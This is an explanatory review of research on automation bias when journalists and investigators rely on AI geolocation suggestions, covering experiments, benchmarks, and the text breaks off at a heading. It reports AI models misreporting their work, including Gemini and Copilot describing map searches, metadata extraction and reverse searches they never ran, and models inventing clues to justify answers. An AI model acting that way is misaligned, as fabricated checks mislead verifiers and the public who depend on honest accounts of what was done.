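# Automation bias among journalists and investigators using AI geolocation suggestions

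## What automation bias means when a photograph is being located

Geolocation means using what a photograph or video shows to work out where it was taken. Journalists, fact-checkers and open-source investigators (people who work from publicly available material) use it to test claims about images. For example, a video is poor evidence of an airstrike on one town if it shows a street in another. For a long time they did this almost entirely by eye. Now they can give the picture to a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text) and get a place name back.

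Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of searching for evidence oneself. Researchers who study how people work with machines developed the idea in the 1990s, largely with simulated cockpits, where the machine was a warning system and the evidence was a set of gauges on the same screen. A verifier, meaning the journalist, fact-checker or investigator who must decide whether a photograph's location is established, needs evidence that someone has to go and find.

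### How a verifier establishes a location

Kohler, Purviance and Luther (2017) describe the usual routine in *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing*. The verifier looks for landmarks, architecture, landscape, and any sign, logo or phone number that can go into a search engine. These clues suggest candidate places. If they don't identify the location, the verifier draws the scene as it would look from above and searches satellite imagery for roads and buildings that match the drawing. This can take hours or days, and it can fail.

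*GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented but realistic example. A photograph on social media supposedly shows a violent protest in a German city, but the road signs and buildings look Austrian. A reverse image search links an unfamiliar logo on one building to a business with offices in three Austrian cities. The investigator sketches the scene from above and searches the satellite imagery one city at a time. After four hours, the investigator finds the building, which shows that the caption was wrong.

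Matching turns a good guess into a location, and it depends on features that stay in place. Kohler and colleagues' drawing guidelines start with roads, then add building outlines and road markings, and leave trees until last. Resemblance alone is weak evidence because many places look alike. Venkatagiri and colleagues cite false positive rates as high as 64.1% when untrained crowds do this kind of search.

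The verifier also has to state how precise the result is. "Austria" is enough to refute the German caption, but showing that a clip of a shooting comes from one checkpoint and not the next one along the road requires a much more precise location. According to Kohler and colleagues, verification work typically needs a specific point.

### When the model goes first

A verifier usually starts with a place proposed by the caption. Venkatagiri and colleagues describe the work as a loop of testing theories against the evidence and forming new theories from it. In their example, the theory came from the caption, and road signs contradicted it. Verifiers could treat a place name from a vision-language model as another theory to test. But while they distrust captions as part of their job, the model's answer often comes with a list of clues from the picture, so it looks like the result of the work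 they were about to do.

A model's written reasoning about a location can mislead. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasoning with that of three champion players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing the location of street-level images. The players typically narrowed the location from coarse to fine. The models' low-scoring answers jumped to a conclusion and then offered clues to justify it. Some of those answers cited checks that never happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no map tool, correctly placed one image in Ukraine but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed a particular village street.

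How someone asks for a location also affects how exact the answer looks. In *GeoContext* (2026), a test of models on photographs, 43.6% of responses named no building when the answer format allowed that, but only 1.6% named none when the format required one. So a verifier who insists on an exact spot will probably get one, whether or not the picture supports it.

An AI-proposed location can still be useful. Searching satellite imagery is the slow part of the work, and a suggestion that names the right town removes most of it. Kohler and colleagues thought in 2017 that automated guesses, though too vague for verification, might make excellent starting points. But the verifier then has one place to confirm, when many places look alike, and less reason to list the others that would fit the same clues.

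### Commission, omission and anchoring

The standard account of automation bias distinguishes two kinds of mistake, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't detect it.

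Model mistakes collected by Talreja and colleagues illustrate how both errors can occur in geolocation. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a white roadside post with an orange reflector for the standard German design and placed a photograph from Czechia in rural Germany. A verifier who accepts "Germany" because of that post makes an error of commission. In another image, a human expert noticed faint long dashes along the edge of the road, which pointed to Norway rather than Sweden. The models' explanations missed small details like this. A verifier who checks only the clues the model lists, without zooming in on the rest of the picture, makes an error of omission.

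Anchoring is a more general idea and needs no machine. It is the pull of a value seen earlier on a final judgement, whether or not that value deserves the weight. Suppose the verifier in the roadside-post case doubts "Germany" and tries Austria next, mainly because it is next door. The verifier has rejected the answer and is still searching around it. (Experimenters can put a number on the pull, the weight of advice: the share of the distance from a first answer to the advice that a person moves.)

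Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A verifier who knows that AI models make things up may therefore be just as prone to these errors.

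To find out why people followed the computer, Skitka then gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine of an aircraft while the gauges pointed to trouble in the other. This time the students saw the reliability of both sources side by side. They generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it. If this carries over to photographs, the main danger is that journalists and investigators will accept a suggested location without opening street view to check it.

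The scenario's result may not carry over fully to locating photographs. The students were given the contrary evidence, while a verifier may need an afternoon to find it. I expect this makes the search more tempting to skip, but the scenario can't show that. Workload probably matters too. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, finds that complacency about automation occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they can on a busy news desk.

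### When following the tool is sensible

Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. Students in Skitka's study who had the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right on average, against 83.68 for those without it, even though the aid made them less accurate on the events where it failed.

The same arithmetic applies to locations. In *GeoAgent* (2026), the best of six student volunteers named the right country for 46.8% of the images, and small models such as GPT-5 Mini clearly beat that. Someone with those skills is sensible to prefer the model's country to their own guess. In *GeoRC*, the three champions got between 90% and 97% of countries right and the best models got about 90%, so a champion has much less reason to defer to a model. These figures come from Google Street View scenes, though, and a shaky phone video of smoke over rooftops could be much harder to locate. The newest models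 in that comparison were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later ones may do better.

How much trust an answer deserves also depends on how precise it is. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, found the right country 84.5% of the time and the right city 14.2% of the time. Its average error was 681 kilometres, inflated by some completely wrong answers. If a model with that record answers "Graz, Austria", a verifier could reasonably rely on the country but should put very little weight on the city.

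The right amount of trust also changes over time. In an article carried by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the investigative group Bellingcat tested the chatbots Bing and Bard around 2023. It found that Bing could not geolocate images on its own and that Bard was little better. Scepticism was right then, but the same scepticism would now lead a beginner to discard useful country-level answers.

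Reliance on an AI geolocation tool becomes automation bias when a verifier trusts its answer more than the tool's track record supports for that kind of image and level of precision, or uses the answer in place of a check that the decision needs. Even when reliance is warranted, the answer is only a best guess. If a newsroom published the country named by a 90% accurate model without checking further, it would be wrong about one time in ten.

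### What would count as evidence

A single mistake is weak evidence of automation bias, because a verifier who followed a usually reliable tool may have been unlucky or may have skipped an obvious check. To tell these apart, it helps to ask separately whether the suggestion changes the verifier's judgement, whether it reduces checking, and whether it leads to wrong conclusions. The answers can differ. A suggestion can move a verifier towards the right place, as intended. Suggestions can also reduce checking for months without causing an error because the model happens to be right, so the verifier may not notice the habit until the model is wrong.

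An experiment could answer all three questions by giving some people a suggested location and others none, making some of the suggestions wrong, and recording what everyone looked up. Existing work falls short of this. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024) recruited 60 people on a university campus and gave each either a search engine or a chatbot to help locate street-level scenes, with two minutes per scene. The chatbot users scored 2,725 points out of 5,000, lower than the search engine users' 3,189. They made about one query per scene, while the others made two, and none of them opened the "Learn more" links in the chatbot's answers. This looks like reduced checking. But over half of the chatbot users also reported trouble phrasing their questions, and nobody could show the chatbot the image, so the study is limited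 evidence of how people treat a location that a model has inferred from a picture.

A small literature search found no experiment that gave professional verifiers AI-proposed locations and measured what they did with them. One may exist, since the search was far from exhaustive.

The nearest substitute is the evaluation in *GroundTruth*, where the suggestions came from people. Eleven expert geolocators searched satellite imagery while a crowd of online workers marked the squares that seemed to match. Ten of the experts had a search area that contained the right place, and six of those picked the right square. Three others chose look-alikes between 200 and 700 metres away, all of which the crowd had marked as likely. One of the three at first disagreed with the crowd about the square but later accepted it. Another had inspected the correct square, which the crowd had also marked, and ruled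 it out because of the angle of the satellite image, so the crowd's marks probably don't explain all of the errors. The evaluation had no comparison group of experts working alone, so it can't show whether the marks did more harm than good. Some of the experts did hide the marks for a while to avoid being "biased", so they at least thought the risk was real.

Experiments on similar tasks, like Skitka's, have the control groups that *GroundTruth* lacks. They can show that a mechanism exists and suggest what drives it, but the size of an effect among students watching gauges is weak evidence of its size among investigators comparing rooftops. Tests of models, such as *GeoContext* and *GeoRC*, show how often suggestions are wrong and in what ways, but they don't include a verifier who must decide whether to believe a suggestion.

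Practitioners' accounts are firsthand, but they disagree. The Association of British Investigators reports that most investigators keep AI to contained tasks where a mistake won't compromise the whole investigation. *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI*, a blog post from ShadowDragon, which sells investigation software, warns that analysts are "skipping the hard parts". Both accounts could be true of different people, but neither measures how often analysts skip the hard parts, and people can't reliably report checks they didn't think to make.

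Documented cases in which a wrong AI location was published in a story or fact-check show that the failure can happen outside a laboratory. They can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because nobody counts the mistakes that verifiers caught or the ones nobody noticed. Even a well-documented case may not show whether the AI's answer changed the verifier's mind or only matched a mistake the verifier had already made.

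## Making a first guess before seeing the AI's answer

A verifier can write down a guess about where a photograph was taken before asking a model. This records what the verifier believed beforehand, so it is possible to measure how much the model's answer swayed them. Guessing first might also make the verifier harder to mislead, because they have already made up their mind, but the experiments only partly support this.

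### Naming the city in a photograph

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment with a task close to geolocation. Ninety-four people in the United States looked at 32 photographs, eight each from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Chicago and New York, and for each one chose between the right city and one wrong one. The researchers left out major landmarks, so people had to rely on cues such as architecture.

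Participants answered on a slider, which showed both their choice and how sure they were. A marker then showed the advice on the slider, and they could move their answer. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, but both groups got the same advice. It was actually the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with small random shifts. Both groups were told that their adviser was right 80% of the time, which was roughly true.

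Accuracy was 72.5% before the advice. It rose by 6.2 percentage points when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and by 3.7 when it was labeled as coming from a person. Participants changed their choice of city, or just their confidence in it, 54.5% of the time when they thought an AI was advising them and 48.2% when they thought a person was. Vodrahalli and colleagues call this the activation rate.

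The researchers ran the same experiment on other tasks, including one for 37 dermatologists:

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Gain, AI label | Gain, human label | Activation, AI label | Activation, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City in a photograph | 72.5% | +6.2 | +3.7 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Period of a painting | 65.7% | +11.8 | +7.1 | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Income from census details | 70.5% | +3.5 | +2.4 | 47.5% | 41.8% |
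| Sarcasm in online posts | 73.1% | +3.3 | +3.3 | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Whether to biopsy a skin lesion (dermatologists) | about 68% | +6.4 | +6.3 | 29.7% | 29.8% |

On average, the lay participants expected an AI to beat a person at every task except sarcasm, which was also the only task where they changed their answers more often when the advice was labeled as human. When they did change an answer, the label had no detectable effect on how much they changed it. So a newsroom's general opinion of a model may affect how often its staff reconsider a location, regardless of what the photograph shows.

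The dermatologists changed their answers less often than the lay participants did, and those with the most years in practice changed theirs least often. That is mildly encouraging for experienced verifiers, though deciding on a biopsy is very different from geolocating an image.

### When the advice was wrong

Vodrahalli and colleagues don't report separate results for the photographs with wrong advice. The 6.2-point gain is a net figure, since some people corrected a mistake and others may have given up a right answer. Someone who copied the advice every time would have scored 80.5%, slightly more than the AI-label group, so relying on it was generally sensible in this experiment.

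The public data could show how often wrong advice led people to change a correct city to a wrong one, but there doesn't seem to be a published count. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) describes a dataset of 34,783 predictions from 1,088 people, including predictions for the city task. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), each record holds the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

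*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) comes closest, with a statistical model of participants' behaviour fitted to data from the city task and three others. The model predicts that people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confidently wrong. This is less worrying than it sounds, because most participants started with the right answer, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them. Becoming less sure also counts as a change, even if they kept the same city.

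Even a full count would rest on very few photographs. Before the random shifts, the advice was right for 87.5% of the 32 city photographs, so it was wrong for only four. Because the advice came from earlier participants, those four photographs tend to fool people anyway, and a wrong final answer could be due to the photograph rather than the advice. A better test would use seeded errors, meaning deliberately wrong suggestions, on photographs that people usually get right.

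*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does report what happened with wrong advice in a similar experiment. Participants chose among three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time. Among the 42 people whose AI gave confidence scores that matched its accuracy on average, the misuse rate (a measure of how often people adopted wrong advice) averaged 28%. They had all made a first guess, so guessing first doesn't always stop people from adopting wrong advice. Neither city experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the guess helped.

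### Measuring the pull on a map

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured how far people moved with the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on advice-taking:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first guess, 1 means they adopted the advice completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from the advice.

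On a map, the weight given to the AI's answer can be calculated from distances instead of slider positions. Suppose a verifier's first guess is 400 km from the AI's pin, and the final answer is on the line between them, 100 km from the pin. The verifier has moved 300 of the 400 km, so the weight is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75.

Final answers will rarely fall on that line. One solution is to count only the part of the movement that goes towards the pin. If *g* is the first guess, *a* the AI's pin and *f* the final answer, all as positions on a flat map, the weight becomes:

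weight = (*f* − *g*) · (*a* − *g*) ÷ |*a* − *g*|²

But now a verifier who moves their guess 300 km towards the pin and 300 km to one side still gets 0.75, even though the new guess is 316 km from the pin. It would make sense to report the remaining distance as well.

The measure is also unreliable when the first guess is already close to the pin. Someone who starts 2 km from the pin and moves 6 km in its direction, overshooting it, has a weight of 3. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1, though Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 to allow for people who became more confident than their adviser. A verifier whose first entry is "no idea" has no weight, even though that verifier may rely on the model most.

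Professionals can also move a long way from their first guess toward the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who made estimates with AI advice gave that advice an average weight of 0.51, and the results suggest that anchoring grew stronger under time pressure. Verifiers working on breaking stories face the same kind of pressure, but there is no comparable figure for geolocation.

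### Why a high weight doesn't prove bias

The weight a verifier gives the AI's pin means little unless we know how accurate both of them are. Suppose the verifier's guesses typically miss by 300 km and the AI's pins by 100 km. If their errors are unrelated and don't lean in a particular direction, the most accurate blend of the two gives the AI a weight of 300² ÷ (300² + 100²), or 0.9. The verifier who moved 0.75 of the way to the AI's pin should therefore have moved further. If the two error sizes are swapped, the best weight for the AI is only 0.1, and 0.75 is far too much.

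Blending two guesses also suits geolocation poorly, because the midpoint between two candidate towns may be a field. A verifier who checks properly will often settle on one of the two towns, which puts the weight on the AI's answer near 0 or 1. A weight of 1 is correct if street imagery confirmed the AI's town.

A study of automation bias needs to compare the weight verifiers give to right and wrong pins. A verifier who averages 0.9 on right pins and 0.1 on wrong ones can tell them apart, while one who averages 0.9 on both can't. The comparison group without advice should also get a second look, because people sometimes change their minds on their own.

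### Judging before or after the machine

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness testimony and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. Participants also saw a fictitious AI's assessment, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the assessment. The other group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement.

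In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first got it right, against 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. Because the people who judged first hadn't seen that answer yet, the gap shows the harm done by seeing it. It doesn't show that judging first protects people. When the researchers then showed them the wrong answer and let them confirm or change their own, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The other group had scored 34.2% at the equivalent step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

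Few of these people copied the AI. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended with its wrong assessment, 32 ended with the right answer, and the other 32 chose "medium". The equivalent in geolocation would be a verifier who correctly places a video in one town, sees the model name another, and writes "somewhere in the region", which avoids publishing a false location but omits the correct one.

A second experiment, with 260 people, used nine cases with more clear-cut testimony, and the AI's assessment was wrong in three of them. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Where the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's answer gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had. The advantage disappeared again once everyone had seen the wrong assessments, with 31.3% of those who judged first getting all three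 cases right, against 29.5% of the others.

I take this as a reason to keep the first guess, but not to expect too much of it. If the guess stays on file, an editor can see that it differed from the model's answer and ask for a check, even if the verifier has since accepted that answer. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that a third party should review cases where the person and the AI differ.

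### Making people think first

Other researchers have had more success. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people's quick judgements so that they think before accepting a suggestion. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. The study compared three forms of forcing:

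- participants decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could update their answer
- participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion

In the comparison conditions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people agreed with it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. But participants who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), and both groups did much better than people without AI (42%).

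These results combine the three forms of forcing, which didn't differ significantly from each other, so they don't show that deciding first in particular caused the effect.

The forced versions had modest drawbacks. Participants rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be chance. The waiting version added half a minute to every question, which would be trivial in an afternoon-long investigation but irritating for someone sorting through hundreds of clips. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with the systems they trusted and preferred.

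Some protection survived here but not in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, possibly because Buçinca and colleagues' participants could see the mistake. The AI had overlooked an ingredient that was visible on the plate. Some geolocation errors are also visible in the image, such as a misread shop sign. But a wrong street can look much like the right one, and then a first guess gives the verifier little basis for disputing the AI's answer.

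Later results are mixed as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mostly helped people who do enjoy it. Investigators who geolocate images in their spare time probably enjoy it too, but nobody has measured this.

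Looking at the evidence first may matter more than committing to an answer. In an anchoring experiment without AI advice, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that a number influenced people's estimates more when they saw it before the background information than after it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews similarly had the most influence when people saw them first, and often didn't change opinions at all when people had already read the reviews. Judging products is very different from identifying locations, but both results suggest that a verifier should note what is in the picture as well as making a guess.

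### Leaving room for "I don't know"

Sometimes the right first entry is that the picture doesn't show enough. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. (Stronger models got most of them right.)

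In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, it rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with AI.

In the same experiment, paying some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. Those with access to AI consulted it slightly less often, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the effect was just as strong.

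Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, so this much deference is unusual. Participants may have deferred so much partly because they knew little about the films. The experiments don't show whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right, and they didn't record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere.

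These experiments didn't require anyone to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so they don't test whether making a first guess reduces automation bias. They do suggest that it's worth writing down whether the picture contains enough to establish a location, and how precisely. "Probably southern Europe, no readable signs, can't name a town" is a useful first entry. If the verifier is sure of a particular street ten minutes later, the file should contain new evidence besides the model's answer.

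### When the first guess is the problem

People can also anchor on their own first guess. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, but Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger sample.

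Committing to a first guess is good if the investigator's confidence in it is deserved. But a beginner who is wrongly sure that a street is in Spain may stick with Spain when the model correctly predicts Portugal. For someone whose guesses are much worse than the model's, a firm commitment could do more harm than good, so it seems sensible to record the guess with a confidence level and no more precision than the picture supports.

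The first guess may not be independent of what the verifier has already read. If a verifier reads a caption that says "Aleppo" and then guesses northern Syria, the guess reflects the caption's influence. Where possible, the person making the first guess should see the picture without its caption.

Some practitioners recommend locating the picture fully by hand before consulting a model. A rough guess is also much quicker than this, taking a few minutes, though no one has measured how much time it adds to real verification work.

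### Starting from a description of the scene

Some tools require the verifier to look at the picture before they show any locations. *SPOT* (Khellaf, Schlicht and colleagues, 2025) describes a map search that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle built for investigative journalists. The verifier types in what the picture shows, such as a supermarket with a car park next to it and a power line within 15 metres. A language model turns the description into a structured query with a search area, objects, their properties and the distances between them. The software then matches the objects to labels in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and displays the results on a map with links to street-level imagery.

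With this method, unlike with a chatbot, the verifier has to decide which features of the photograph matter, and the search can return several places that fit instead of one. Both differences should make it easier to keep alternatives in mind.

Nobody seems to have tested whether SPOT reduces anchoring. Khellaf and colleagues tested how well language models translated 195 queries that journalists and fact-checkers at Deutsche Welle had written while trying to locate sample images. SPOT's model got 92% of the search areas and 96% of the objects (ignoring their properties) right, but only 48% of the relations between objects. A mistake in a relation could remove the correct place from the results without the verifier noticing, which would lead to an error of omission.

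The search area is another weak point. Of the 195 test queries, 143 named one. If the verifier takes the area from a caption or a chatbot's answer, the search can only find places consistent with that suggestion.

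## Reading the AI's pin, confidence and reasons

When a verifier asks a model where a photograph was taken, the answer usually includes a place and a list of clues meant to explain it, and sometimes a confidence level. A convincing explanation supports a location only if the model gives convincing explanations less often when it is wrong than when it is right. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a verifier's confidence in the answer from 70% to only about 72%. If only 20% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, confidence should rise to about 91%.

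### Comparing models' reasons with experts'

The most direct evidence on the quality of models' reasons comes from *GeoRC*, in which Talreja and colleagues compared models with three GeoGuessr champions. The champions wrote 800 explanations for 500 street-level scenes. All three explained 150 of the scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves. Each explanation lists clues in the picture and the parts of the world they point to.

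The researchers scored a model's list of clues against a champion's list for the same scene. Precision is the average support for the model's clues in the champion's list, and recall is the average support for the champion's clues in the model's list. The F1 score combines the two into one number out of 100, which is low if either is low. A small language model did the scoring, and its scores differed from the champions' own grading by about 12 points on average.

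| Who wrote the explanation | Right country | F1 score of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Champions | 90–97% | 56.7 (compared with each other) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Language model given the place but no picture | – | 18.1 |

The gap between the best models and the champions is much wider for explanations than for identifying the country. GPT-4.1's explanations scored highest of any model's, although it identified far fewer countries correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

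The last row shows how well a language model did without the pictures. The researchers told it the country and city and asked it for the clues. Llama 3.2, which was given the pictures, scored only six points higher.

The F1 score measures how closely a model's clues match an expert's, not whether they are true. A model loses points for a real clue that the champion didn't mention, so a score of 43 doesn't mean that 57% of its clues were false. The champions scored only 57 against each other. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of 63.2 on this benchmark for a system that draws on a library of geographic skills, close to the champions' 65.4.

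### Reasons that come after the answer

James Hays, one of the *GeoRC* researchers, noticed that when models invent a clue, it often fits the correct country. He suspects that they recognise a place from many features at once and then look for supporting evidence, some of it real and some made up (Georgia Tech, 2026). This hypothesis fits the results and could explain why models' weaker answers start with the conclusion and then justify it. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a study of vision-language models' reasoning more generally, also found only a weak link between a correct final answer and reasoning that matches the picture.

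A false clue can't count as support for the location, and a verifier who catches one should look harder at the other clues. If Hays is right, though, the false clue doesn't show that the location is wrong.

Talreja and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes into several types. One is treating a feature that many countries share as if it were unique to one. GPT-5, for example, placed an Indonesian scene in the Philippines partly because of banana and cassava plants. Another is inventing details, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory in an Indian landscape as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. The models also cited clues that were true but useless. Llama 3.2 correctly placed one scene in Australia, but its reasons included a blue sky with white clouds.

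Image size can also change the model's answer. The researchers shrank two pictures from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256 and asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, to locate both versions. Its guess for one picture moved from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine, and for the other from Vermont to the Cotswolds in England. People could still make out the power lines and road signs in the small versions. A verifier should therefore give the model the largest available copy, and be suspicious if the model names a different country for another copy.

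### Real clues and invented checks

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photographs and asked for the location, date and photographer of each. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of the 280 answers got all three right. That score understates how well the chatbots could geolocate, because they did better on locations than on dates or photographers. The models are also old now (the newest was GPT-5), but the test is still useful for the kinds of mistake it recorded.

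One photograph showed the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. Grok's answer drew on the buildings and a car's licence plate, which pointed to Europe, and on a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It concluded that the floods were in Venice, Italy. Grok had read the shirt correctly, so to catch the mistake a reader had to notice that the words on a shirt are poor evidence of where a photograph was taken.

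Copilot's report on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar wrongly placed the scene at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and named John Smith as the photographer. According to the report, Copilot had extracted the file's metadata, run reverse image searches on three services, analysed shadows and searched US copyright records. The file was a screenshot and didn't contain the metadata that Copilot had supposedly found.

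Few people would mistake earthquake damage in Myanmar for central Moscow. But if Copilot had named a plausible town in Myanmar, the same report would have looked thorough, and studying the photograph wouldn't have shown otherwise. To find out, the reader would have had to ask for the search results or repeat a search.

Later chatbots still produce this kind of detail. In a trial that began in February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about online claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but doesn't give an error rate. ChatGPT wrote that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, which it said an Israeli news outlet had posted on a specific date. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or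 videos, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date.

The best models now locate photographs much more accurately, as Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) shows. On 6,000 Flickr photographs, without search tools, the company's Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37 kilometres and came within one kilometre 23.7% of the time. Two weaker models mislocated a pub in Cape Town called the "Stags Head" because they associated the name with a more famous pub in New Zealand. One answered Wellington and the other Melbourne. As with the shirt, the models drew the wrong conclusion from a real clue.

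### Whether readers can tell the difference

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used maths problems and factual questions to test whether better models also write explanations that make their remaining mistakes easier to spot. They measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification, giving both equal weight so that a rater couldn't score well by accepting everything.

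The more accurate models tended to do worse on this measure, mostly because the justifications for their wrong answers were harder to fault. Changing the style or adding suitably cautious wording didn't help. Raters did better when they were given new information, such as outside fact-checking or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Most of the raters were language models. In a small check, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. The study did not use photographs, but if the pattern carries over, a better geolocation model will make fewer mistakes, and verifiers will be less likely to catch them by reading its reasons.

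### When explanations increase reliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested how explanations affect people's decisions when they have advice from an AI. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who got its advice saw how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer tended to do better when it was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions they did worse when it was wrong.

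Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar effect in a task closer to verification. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant passages from it, and the third saw an explanation by a second AI:

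| What people could consult | Details accepted | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds |

The people with explanations accepted too many details, given that 70% were right, and they caught fewer of the errors than either of the other groups. They also trusted the first AI more, though they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or passages. The researchers had instructed the second AI to justify the answer, but the people who read its explanations believed it was checking the answer.

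The three groups were about equally accurate on simple details, including the study's location. This is only mildly encouraging for geolocation, because those articles stated the location, while a verifier has to infer it from several clues. That is more like the complex details, where people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article.

### When explanations make checking cheap

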